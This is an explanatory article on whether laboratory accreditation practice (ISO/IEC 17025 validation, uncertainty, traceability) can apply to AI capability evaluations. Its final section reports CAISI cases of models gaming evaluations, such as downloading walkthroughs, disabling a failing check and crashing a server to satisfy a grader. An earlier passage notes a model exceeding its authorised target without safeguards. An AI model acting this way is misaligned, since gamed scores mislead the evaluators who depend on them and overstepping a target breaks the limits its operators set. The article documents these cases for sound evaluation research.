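# Method validation and measurement uncertainty in AI capability evaluations

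## What does laboratory accreditation demand, and what is an AI capability evaluation?

Laboratory accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to do the tests in a stated scope. Testing and calibration laboratories, including those that test drinking water, steel, food or toxicology samples, are accredited against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Among other things, it requires laboratories to use validated methods, evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements and link their results to an accepted reference.

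An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks run on an AI model to find out what it can do, for instance whether it could help an attacker break into a computer network. The organisation that runs the tasks, the evaluator, has the role that a laboratory has in other kinds of testing. Whether an evaluator could meet the standard that a water laboratory meets depends on what the standard requires and how the evaluator works.

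### Who vouches for whom

A laboratory's customer, perhaps a water company or a regulator, needs a test result but cannot check the chemistry behind it. An accreditation body (UKAS in the United Kingdom, DAkkS in Germany) sends the laboratory assessors who know the kind of test concerned. They read records, question the staff and watch them work. The things they look for include trained staff, calibrated equipment, proper sampling, valid test methods and traceability to national standards, according to UKAS's *Laboratory accreditation* page. If the assessors are satisfied, the body grants accreditation for a listed scope and sends them back at intervals.

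Accreditation covers only a stated scope of work. Under clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), a laboratory must document the range of activities for which it conforms to the standard and may claim conformity for that range only. A laboratory accredited to test water for lead is not thereby accredited to test it for pesticides. Some laboratories hold a flexible scope, which lets them change methods within stated limits. Accreditation also does not certify any single result, since assessors do not see the customer's sample. It gives the customer reason to believe that the laboratory's errors are rare and that its own checks will catch most of them.

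This also distinguishes the standard from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The two have much in common, but ISO/IEC 17025 also requires competence, so a laboratory with orderly records should still fail if its test for lead cannot detect lead. LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* describes accreditation as formal recognition that a laboratory has demonstrated this competence.

Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. According to European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026), 44 of the association's 47 members have signed its mutual recognition agreement. The association scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had carried out 12 by the end of June. A new global body was due to re-evaluate European Accreditation itself in the second half of the year.

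That body is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, or Global ACI. It was formed on 1 January 2026 by the merger of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certification. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) gives its reach as 142 countries and describes a single recognition arrangement that replaces the previous two. The merger is not quite complete. DAkkS (2026) reports that it attended the April meetings in Prague as an observer because Germany was waiting for changes to the new body's statutes before deciding whether to join. DAkkS also notes that mutual recognition follows only where a law, or a contract in a voluntary scheme, refers to the arrangement. This condition applies to any new field of testing.

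Global ACI is reissuing ILAC's guides under its own document numbers, so readers will find two sets of numbers. The publications list on UKAS's *Laboratory accreditation* page matches old numbers to new. The text below gives the current number with the old one beside it.

ISO first issued the standard in 1978 as Guide 25. It became a full standard in 1999, and the current third edition appeared in November 2017. This edition replaced some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones, which leaves room for kinds of test its drafters did not have in mind. It also defines a laboratory as a body that performs testing, calibration or related sampling, whatever its size, so an organisation that tests AI models fits the definition.

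ISO/IEC 17025 does not appear to be under revision. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2017 edition on 18 August 2023, and because ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, the next review is due by 2028. ILAC's *Secretariat Update* (2025) listed the ISO revision groups ILAC was following, including one for inspection bodies (ISO/IEC 17020) but none for ISO/IEC 17025. European Accreditation (2026) announced new editions of ISO/IEC 17020 and of the standard for certifying persons, both published in spring 2026. UKAS still accredits laboratories to the 2017 text of ISO/IEC 17025. The standard could still change indirectly, because it takes its definitions of validation and verification from a shared dictionary of measurement terms, and a new edition of that dictionary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was in draft in 2026.

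### Five clauses and a bottle of tap water

Suppose a regulator limits lead in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory has to report on the water from one kitchen tap. A technician fills a bottle, adds acid to keep the lead dissolved, and feeds the water into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks the sample into charged atoms and counts those with the mass of lead. To convert the count into a concentration, the technician must compare it with counts from solutions whose lead content is already known.

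Clause 6.5, on metrological traceability, covers those known solutions. Under the formal definition, which *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024) from INAB, the Irish accreditation body, takes from the vocabulary, a result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. In the lead test, the laboratory buys a certified lead solution, and the producer's certificate ties its content to the International System of Units (SI). The laboratory dilutes the solution with calibrated glassware and uses it to calibrate the instrument, with a document for each link in the chain. If the SI offers no suitable reference, the laboratory may use another. BIPM (2026), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, describes traceability as a link from workplace measurements to the SI or to other internationally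 accepted references. The ILAC policy on traceability is ILAC-P10, which Global ACI will replace with TECH-1-011.

Clause 7.2 covers the choice of method and distinguishes verification from validation, which are often confused. In the definitions that ISO/IEC borrow, verification is objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements, and validation is verification where those requirements are adequate for an intended use. For example, to validate a method for measuring lead in water, its developers show that it detects lead well below the legal limit, that other metals do not interfere, that it correctly measures a known amount of added lead, and that repeated measurements agree. A laboratory that adopts the published method unchanged only has to verify it, by showing that its own staff can reach the published performance on its own instrument. If the laboratory modifies the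 method, uses it outside its intended scope or develops its own, it must validate the method. The standard gives the example of using a method for measuring nitrogen in water on human serum.

A method is therefore valid only for a particular purpose. A laboratory can flawlessly verify a method that is wrong for the customer's question, because verification starts from requirements that somebody else chose.

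Clause 7.6 covers measurement uncertainty, the stated spread of values that one could reasonably assign to the quantity measured. The laboratory must identify what contributes to that spread. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Technical Guide 2* (2023) notes that this includes sampling, and gives a worked example on fluoride in water. For lead in tap water, the certified solution, the pipettes and instrument drift each contribute a little, but sampling can contribute far more. Water that stood overnight in a lead pipe carries much more lead than water from a tap that has run for several minutes, so two careful technicians can collect very different samples from one kitchen. UKAS's LAB 37, a separate document for drinking-water laboratories, sets requirements for sampling as well as testing. Suppose that, with everything counted, the laboratory arrives at 9.4 micrograms per litre, give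 or take 0.8. The general guide to calculating uncertainty in testing, which ILAC (2021) issued as ILAC-G17, is now Global ACI's TECH-1-003.

A sound method can still give wrong results on a particular day, so clause 7.7 requires laboratories to keep checking that their results are valid. With every batch, the technician in the lead laboratory runs a blank of pure water, which should read zero, and a control sample of known lead content. The technician plots the control readings over time to detect drift. Laboratories also use outside checks. In an interlaboratory comparison, two or more laboratories test the same or similar samples under conditions fixed in advance. Proficiency testing is an interlaboratory comparison that judges participants against criteria set beforehand. For example, a provider sends portions of one water sample to many laboratories and scores each on how accurate its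 result is. Global ACI's policy on taking part in proficiency testing is TECH-1-008, formerly ILAC-P9.

Last, clause 7.8 governs the report. It identifies the sample and the method and gives the result, with the uncertainty wherever that affects how the customer should read it. If the laboratory also declares that the water passes or fails, it needs a decision rule, a rule for how uncertainty counts in the verdict. The invented tap shows why. At 9.4 the water is under the limit of 10. But the spread reaches 10.2, so a stricter rule, one that passes only results at least 0.8 below the limit, would refuse to pass it. Both verdicts come from the same measurement, and a customer who does not know the rule does not know what "pass" means. (The guide to decision rules is TECH-1-002, formerly ILAC-G8.)

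### One capability evaluation from start to finish

The closest thing to a common procedure for AI evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guide is for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, and covers tests that software grades automatically. It refers readers elsewhere for the further difficulties of tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, though much of its advice is meant to apply to those tests too. An invented example of such a multi-step test shows an evaluation from start to finish.

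Suppose an evaluator has to find out how well a new model can exploit software flaws. It first writes down why it is testing, what it will measure, and what it will leave out. It might measure breaking into small web applications without human help, and leave out tricking employees into giving up passwords. The model may have been trained on public task sets, and some of those are so easy for current models that scores no longer distinguish one model from another. So the evaluator assembles 200 private tasks, each a small program with a planted flaw and a hidden string of characters that only a successful attacker can read.

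The model needs a harness to attempt these tasks. The harness is software that presents the task, gives the model a command line inside an isolated computer, returns the output of its commands, keeps a record of earlier steps and stops the attempt when a budget runs out. Ready-made frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot provide many of these functions. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the harness is equipment because clause 6.4 includes software that can influence the results. The evaluator first tests the harness on a handful of tasks and usually finds bugs.

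The next step is elicitation, which means prompting, tuning and equipping a model so that it shows what it can do. On a first attempt the model may misread the instructions or refuse to attack anything. The evaluator then rewrites the prompt, raises the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers) and perhaps adds a tool. The evaluator also decides whether to test with the developer's safeguards on or off. The item under test is the model together with all of these choices.

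The evaluator uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests a few tasks for first exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Here that might mean 5, 145 and 50 tasks. No one looks at the 50 until tuning ends, because a prompt tuned on the tasks that produce the score will make the model look more capable than it is. The guide describes failing to keep them separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

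In the final run, the model attempts each of the 50 tasks ten times, for 500 attempts in all. One attempt per task would not be enough because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but outputs vary even at zero, for reasons such as how a provider groups requests. Providers may also serve different versions of the same model, some less capable, so the evaluator compares early results with the developer's published scores and investigates any large gap.

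Grading is simple in this example because an attempt succeeds if the model finds the hidden string. Where answers are free text, a second language model often grades them against a written scheme, and people check a sample of its grades. The evaluator also reads transcripts, because the totals don't show whether a model came across a leftover solution file or wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The evaluator then has to choose how to calculate the score. Say the model succeeded in 150 of the 500 attempts, spread over 30 of the 50 tasks. Its average success rate is 30 per cent, but if a task counts as solved when any one of its ten attempts succeeds, the score is 60 per cent.

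Finally, the evaluator reports the score with a statement of uncertainty, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompts, settings and state of the safeguards. Judging what a score of 30 or 60 per cent implies about real-world danger is a separate step, and the International Network left the interpretation of results out of its guide.

Compared with the lead test, this procedure has three problems. The score depends on the evaluator's skill and effort in elicitation, it varies from run to run, and evaluators have no agreed reference standard for hacking ability comparable to the certified lead solution.

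The question matters in 2026 because lawmakers and AI developers now call for outside evaluators, but there is no settled way to tell which are competent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the International Network notes, already requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements resemble clauses 7.2 and 7.7 of ISO/IEC 17025. The Network's own guide is advisory, and no assessor checks evaluators against it. The Network expects many new evaluators to be short of money, but its guide does not specify which practices they should prioritise. ISO/IEC 17025 already has assessors, peer evaluation and recognition across borders, and its scope does not exclude AI evaluators. But an evaluator applying for accreditation would first have to state what quantity its score measures.

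## What exactly is measured, and can the score be traced to a reference?

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's vocabulary, specifying one requires the kind of quantity, the body or substance that carries it, and the state of that body or substance. JCGM adds that chemists sometimes mistakenly use the name of a substance as the measurand. For example, the measurand could be the mass of lead in a litre of water from a particular tap after the water has stood overnight, but not simply "lead".

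Like "lead", "cyber capability" does not specify a quantity, and it is arguably a vaguer term, since chemists agree on what lead is. One evaluator might count the known flaws that a model can exploit, and another the new flaws it can find. The model might work alone or with an expert, for ten minutes or a week, against a defended network or an open one. Each set of choices gives a different quantity. The invented evaluator in the previous section measured only the average success rate over ten attempts at each of 50 private tasks, with one harness, one set of prompts and one budget. That is specific enough to be a measurand, but it is defined only by the evaluator's procedure.

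### Quantities that exist only through a procedure

Some quantities in other fields are also defined by the procedure used to measure them. To measure the hardness of steel, a technician presses a diamond tip or a hard ball into it with a set force and measures the dent. The steel's hardness is the number this procedure gives, whereas the amount of lead in water doesn't depend on how it is measured. A different tip or force gives a different hardness number on a different scale.

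Metrologists call this a method-defined measurand. CCQM (2019), the international committee for chemical and biological measurement, takes its definition from the ISO standard for producers of reference materials. Under that definition, a documented and widely accepted procedure defines the quantity, and only results from that procedure are comparable. One of the committee's examples is extractable lead in soil, which, unlike lead in tap water, depends on the procedure. A laboratory treats the soil with a chosen acid for a chosen time and measures the lead that comes out. A stronger acid brings out more, so the amount of extractable lead is not defined until the acid is specified.

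A capability score looks like this kind of quantity, one defined by its method, with elicitation in place of the acid. On that reading, the evaluator no longer has to claim that 30 per cent is the model's true hacking ability, and can work out the uncertainty. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies its ordinary approach to uncertainty to quantities defined by a standard method. The uncertainty then depends on how well repeated results agree and how well the laboratory believes it has carried out the method. NIST also wants laboratories to identify the defining method in their reports and give the quantity a name that shows it depends on a method, for instance by adding the word "conventional". Evaluators could easily follow that advice.

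Defining a score by a fixed procedure raises serious objections. The procedure may suit some models better than others, making the test harder for a model whose developer built it to work differently. Metallurgists faced a similar problem because a tip and load that suit hard steel do not work on soft brass, so they developed several hardness scales and rough conversions between them. Unlike in hardness testing, a developer can also train a model on public tasks or tune it to a known harness, which raises the score without making the model better at anything else. Finally, the customer usually wants to know how dangerous a model is, and a score tied to one procedure may not track that. A later section returns to this question of construct validity.

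Capability scores are also weak on the "widely accepted" part of the definition. CCQM applies four criteria when it decides which method-defined measurands national measurement institutes may list in an international database. The quantity must fall within the committee's field, and the method must have international agreement, give a stable reference point over time, and be at the top of its calibration hierarchy. Moisture in grain fails these criteria because national oven methods differ widely in procedure and result. Protein in blood fails because antibody test kits disagree with one another. Protein in food, measured by the long-established Kjeldahl method, fails partly because the method measures nitrogen and converts it to protein with a factor that varies by type of food.

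A quantity that fails these criteria is kept out of the database, but Kjeldahl remains a reference method in the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code. The criteria are therefore stricter than anything an evaluator would face when seeking accreditation for routine testing. Capability scores would fail at least two of them, agreement and stability. When a quantity fails, CCQM's remedy is to define it more narrowly, and for food protein it suggests the amount of nitrogen in the sample. An evaluator can do the same now by reporting success on 50 named tasks instead of cyber capability.

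### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A result from September 2026 shows how much the procedure can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how AI systems learn. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Semi-Private set of games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

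The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. With this harness, Astra keeps its private reasoning, which the evaluator cannot read, from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the system condenses it (compaction), whereas a simpler harness would cut off the beginning.

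ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
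| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different rows because each is the best of six, and that selection is part of the procedure. With the Standard harness, the score varies by 45 points as the effort changes. More effort did not always raise the score, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the score varies by about 3 points, though a score that close to 100 has little room to move.

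One kind of score can't currently be converted into the other, because nobody has the quantities needed to correct for the harness's effect on performance. Metrologists routinely make such corrections when an instrument disturbs the thing it measures. In JCGM's example, connecting a voltmeter to a battery can lower the battery's voltage, but a technician who knows the internal resistance of both can calculate what the voltage was before. A harness disturbs a model's performance in a roughly similar way, but the gap in the table ranges from 36 to 81 points for one model on one set of games, so no single correction would work even there.

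The right harness is disputed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, with a sixth of the output tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). OpenAI argues that customers use the model with these settings on. The company has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later pointed the same way.

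ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every provider under the same conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with. Another concern is that a high score with an elaborate harness may reflect the skill of the people who built it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history does not give it knowledge of any particular game.

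It is more sensible to treat these as two measurands than as a right and a wrong measurement of one. ARC Prize in effect does this, and now reports both scores with labels. Readers have been less careful to separate them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large rise from Sol's 7.8.

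The label "Provider Adapter" covers a different procedure for each provider, because each adapter uses that provider's own features. Strictly speaking, two companies' scores under this label are therefore not comparable as method-defined results. Only the Standard harness supports that comparison, but it tests some models in a way that nobody uses them.

### What belongs to the item under test

Laboratories distinguish the item they test from the equipment they test it with. The harness counts as equipment, as the previous section explained, but compaction is a feature that OpenAI offers with its model. If compaction is part of the model, the Standard harness tested Astra without one of its features, and if it is part of the equipment, ARC Prize adjusted its equipment to suit one manufacturer. Either position is defensible, so the evaluator has to choose one and write it down before the test.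 The item under test is then the model and whichever settings, tools and safeguards the evaluator counts as part of it, and everything else goes into the description of the method.

At least six things must be held fixed for a score to have a single meaning, and the harness is the most visible of them. Another is the checkpoint, a saved version of the model's parameters, because developers update models and may keep the old name. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable versioning among the obstacles to reproducing machine learning results. ARC Prize's configuration files for each new model record its name, reasoning level and token limits, which is a good start, though one name may cover several checkpoints.

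Tools can change a result as much as memory can. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

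Safeguards matter most for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one test without production safeguards. A customer who uses the model with safeguards on has a different item from the one tested.

In its July rerun, OpenAI capped the model's working memory at 175,000 tokens, whereas the official harness used 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equal here because the game grids turn into about one token per character. In ordinary English, where a token covers several characters, the same substitution would make the limit several times larger.

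The serving provider belongs on the list for the reason given in the previous section. Even a single provider can offer more than one way to access a model. OpenAI tells developers to use its newer interface instead of an older one, and says it has traced surprisingly low scores to generic harnesses that dropped the model's reasoning.

With all this fixed, the invented evaluator's measurand might be the mean success rate over ten attempts at each of 50 listed tasks, for one identified checkpoint on the developer's own servers, with safeguards off, high reasoning effort, a command line and no other tools, two million tokens per attempt, and version 1.4 of the harness. The definition must also state the scoring rule, because the choice of rule alone could double the invented score. The definition is clumsy, but a second evaluator could measure the quantity it describes.

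### Traceability where no unit exists

Even with a defined measurand, a score needs metrological traceability to connect it to a reference outside the evaluator's organization. Traceability requires a documented chain of calibrations from the result to the reference. Under JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, the reference can be a unit, a measurement standard or a measurement procedure, provided that the laboratory states when it used the reference to set up its calibrations. JCGM warns that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

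Traceability is also a property of a single result. UKAS (2019), in a policy edition it has since replaced, calls the common expression "the equipment is traceable" incorrect, because the result also depends on trained staff, defined procedures and regular checks. By the same reasoning, a set of tasks could not be traceable in itself, and an evaluator that bought a well-made set would still have to show that it ran the tasks properly.

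Some capability scores may only rank models. A model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks is probably better than one that solves 30 per cent, but there is no reason to call it twice as capable. Metrologists call such quantities ordinal. *VIM4 CD* (2021), the JCGM's draft of the next metrology vocabulary, still counts them as measurable, so being ordinal would not by itself disqualify a score as a measurement.

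Where the SI offers no suitable reference, ISO/IEC 17025 allows two alternatives, which IAS (2025), a US accreditation body, describes in a policy for proficiency-testing providers and producers of reference materials. The first is to use the certified values of reference materials from a competent producer. The second is to document a suitable comparison with reference procedures, specified methods or consensus standards that are clearly described and accepted as fit for the intended use. CALA, a Canadian accreditation body, gives laboratories much the same options where SI units are "not possible or not relevant". The international policy behind such documents is ILAC-P10. ILAC's *Publications List* shows the 2020 edition, and the June update from UKAS (2026) does not include the policy among its reissued documents.

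Laboratory medicine already uses alternatives of this kind on a large scale. According to *Historical developments* (2022) by JCTLM, the field's joint committee on traceability, medical laboratories can trace only a minority of their measurands to the SI. In 2020, ISO standards accepted other routes with a more modest aim. Different measuring systems should agree closely enough on the same patient samples that any differences do not change the clinical interpretation. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be agreement close enough that any differences do not change a decision about a model. Evaluators therefore do not have to invent a unit of capability, but they do need something that can serve as the reference.

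### Answer keys and human baselines

The obvious candidate for a reference is the answer key. Each task comes with a correct answer or a set of test cases (small programs that check whether the model's work does what it should), much as a bottle of solution comes with a certified lead content. But a certified reference material, in the definition that IAS (2022) takes from the vocabulary, also comes with documents from an authoritative body that state its value, uncertainty and traceability. Answer keys rarely come with an error rate, and when people have checked them, the rates have been high.

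In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that developers had competed on since August 2024. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, the rate for the whole set is probably much lower, but it is at least about 16 per cent. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, found flaws in about 30 per cent of 731 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

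These errors do not average out, because a test case that rejects correct work lowers the score of every model that does the work correctly. This effect grows as models improve, since faulty tasks make up more of their remaining failures. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, which raises scores. To use answer keys as references, an evaluator would have to check them itself, estimate how many are wrong, and name the version. FrontierMath results from before and after June 2026, for example, refer to different keys. UKAS similarly regards most reference materials as critical consumables whose suitability the laboratory has to demonstrate.

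Even a perfect answer key calibrates only the grading. In the invented cyber test, the answer to each task is a hidden string, so it is almost certain whether the model found it. It is less certain whether a different harness would have helped the model find more strings, and the key can't be used to check that.

Human baselines seem to make a better reference because they tie the score to something people understand. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

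The baseline leaves out people who gave up, which makes it more demanding than the typical participant's performance. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they earned a bonus for finishing a game but not for finishing it in few moves, which the score rewards. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. Both can be true, because some people may solve a game that others cannot, and those who solve it may do so slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent is much closer to human level if that level is taken to be 48 per cent rather than 100.

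The expense of skilled labour also limits this reference. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Timing a person with a stopwatch makes the length traceable to the SI second, and most capability scores lack that kind of traceability. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. Each measurement would take a skilled person at least a working day, and several people would have to attempt each task to show how much the times vary. METR therefore has the fewest measured times for long tasks, which are the ones now needed to evaluate the strongest models.

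### A frozen model and a fixed procedure

Suppose instead that evaluators agreed on one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and never changed it. Before testing anything new, each evaluator would run this model through its own harness and compare the result with an agreed value, as a laboratory does with a control sample. As a physical object, the model would be an excellent reference material. IAS's definition requires material that is homogeneous and stable, and copies of a file can be identical to the last bit, unlike steel blocks. A frozen model also cannot have trained on tasks written after its release.

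A frozen model's score is less stable than its file because the score also depends on the software and hardware that run the model. Somebody would have to assign the agreed value by running the model many times under a specified procedure. A greater weakness is that the frozen model may not behave like the newer models that evaluators want to measure. Medical laboratories have a similar problem, called a matrix effect, in which other substances in blood alter an instrument's response. An instrument can therefore read a clean reference solution correctly but misread patients' samples. Similarly, an older model that makes little use of retained reasoning might score exactly its agreed value on a harness that cuts a newer model's score by a third or more. The frozen model would reveal a broken harness but could miss one that is unsuitable for newer models. As evaluators move to harder tasks,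 it will also eventually solve none of them, which would make it of little use as a control.

The remaining candidate is a reference implementation of the procedure itself, meaning one published harness with fixed settings that defines the score. This fits the standard's fallback best, because the fallback expressly allows specified methods, and it follows from treating the score as method-defined. ARC Prize already has most of the parts. Its *Benchmarking agent* describes how anyone can copy the harness, choose one of the stored model configurations and run the games, and it specifies the format in which a model must state its moves. OpenAI could make its July complaint only because the official harness was open to inspection.

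Publishing a method meets the fallback's requirement that it be "clearly described". The method must also be accepted as fit for its use, and a developer whose model does badly on it has a strong incentive to object, as OpenAI did. The fallback also requires a comparison, which needs results from more than one evaluator, and there are few of those so far (a later section discusses them).

A frozen model and a reference implementation would work better together than apart. An evaluator could install the published harness, confirm that the frozen model scores within the agreed range, and then test a new model with nothing else changed. This would give the new score a short but documented traceability chain. However, good elicitation requires changing the harness when the new model underperforms, for example by rewriting a prompt or adding a tool. After such a change, the check on the frozen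 model no longer applies to the procedure in use, and the evaluator needs new evidence that the altered method works.

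## Which laboratory validation checks carry over to AI evaluations?

Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, publishes a guide to method validation that applies across fields of testing, *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025). A companion template, *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (2025), sets out the order of work. The laboratory finishes developing the method, writes it down, lists the properties it will check and sets a target for each. Someone must approve this plan before experiments start, because a laboratory that has already seen its data can usually choose a target that the data meet.

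Chemists call these properties performance characteristics. The table gives each one with its nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation.

| Characteristic | Meaning in a laboratory | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Other substances in the sample do not disturb the result | The score responds to the capability, and leaked answers, shortcuts or broken tools do not affect it | Carries over with changes |
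| Working range | Interval over which results have an acceptable uncertainty | Span of ability between a floor, where models solve almost no tasks, and a ceiling, where they solve almost all | Carries over |
| Trueness (measured as bias) | Closeness of the average of many results to a reference value | Human labels can serve as the reference for the grader, but the score as a whole has none | Carries over for the grader; no counterpart for the score |
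| Repeatability | Spread of results from one analyst with one instrument over a short time | Spread when an evaluator reruns an unchanged set-up | Carries over |
| Within-laboratory precision | Spread across days, analysts and instruments in one laboratory | Spread when different staff rebuild the set-up on different days | Carries over |
| Between-laboratory precision | Spread across laboratories | Spread across evaluators | Carries over, though few comparisons exist |
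| Robustness (or ruggedness) | Performance stays acceptable under minor changes in conditions | Score stays stable under changes to prompt format, provider and settings | Carries over with changes |
| Detection limit | Lowest concentration that the method can detect with stated confidence | Weakest capability that the evaluation would reveal | Carries over with changes |

Trueness is the hardest of these for AI evaluators to assess. Eurachem gives three ways to estimate bias: measure a certified reference material, add a known amount of the substance to a sample, or compare results with another method. AI evaluators have no certified model to measure, and nobody knows how to add a measured amount of hacking skill to a model. Eurachem also considers comparison with a reference method inapplicable when the method being validated defines the quantity, as an evaluation arguably does for a capability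 score.

Checking precision and robustness requires no reference value, because the laboratory only compares its own results with one another. However, ten attempts per task with one set-up measure only repeatability. To capture the spread within a laboratory, Eurachem recommends a nested design, with a few measurements on each of several days and, if possible, different analysts and instruments. In its comparison, eleven groups of two measurements give 10 degrees of freedom for estimating the spread between days, against 5 for six groups of three, and require only four more measurements. For an AI evaluator, each group would be a fresh build of the whole set-up, ideally by a different engineer. Running eleven builds twice each would therefore give more information about the spread within the laboratory than running one build 22 times.

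### Leaked answers and shortcuts as interference

Laboratories generally check selectivity first, because the other characteristics mean little if the method responds to the wrong substance. In the lead test, another metal might add to the instrument's count. The technician therefore measures a blank, adds the suspected metal to a sample to see whether the reading changes, and checks some samples with an independent method.

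In an AI evaluation, the interference is often a way to get the right answer without the capability being tested. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this evaluation cheating. They define it as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not depend on what the model intended. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

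CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for both, using a language model to read the transcripts, and people checked each apparent success. Three sets of tasks produced examples:

- Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a secret string. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found.
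- SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair set described earlier, asks for fixes to real bugs. OpenAI's o3 looked up later versions of the code, in which somebody had already fixed the bug. Another model, o4-mini, disabled a failing check when it should have corrected the fault behind it.
- CVE-Bench requires the model to attack a server through one particular known flaw. GPT-4o took a server down by sending it endless random data, which the grader accepted.

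Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of all attempts on Cybench, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8 per cent on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. If models succeed in 30 per cent of attempts, as in the invented cyber test, a 4.8 per cent cheating rate means 16 per cent of the successes are false.

The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of overfitting to the tests came from o4-mini. Those cases were 0.2 per cent of all the logs but 1 per cent of o4-mini's. Such interference distorts comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

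Keeping tasks private does not prevent cheating. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks, and it had the highest cheating rate of the three. A model can exploit a loophole in the grader just as well when the task is private. Several of the CVE-Bench loopholes worked for more than one model.

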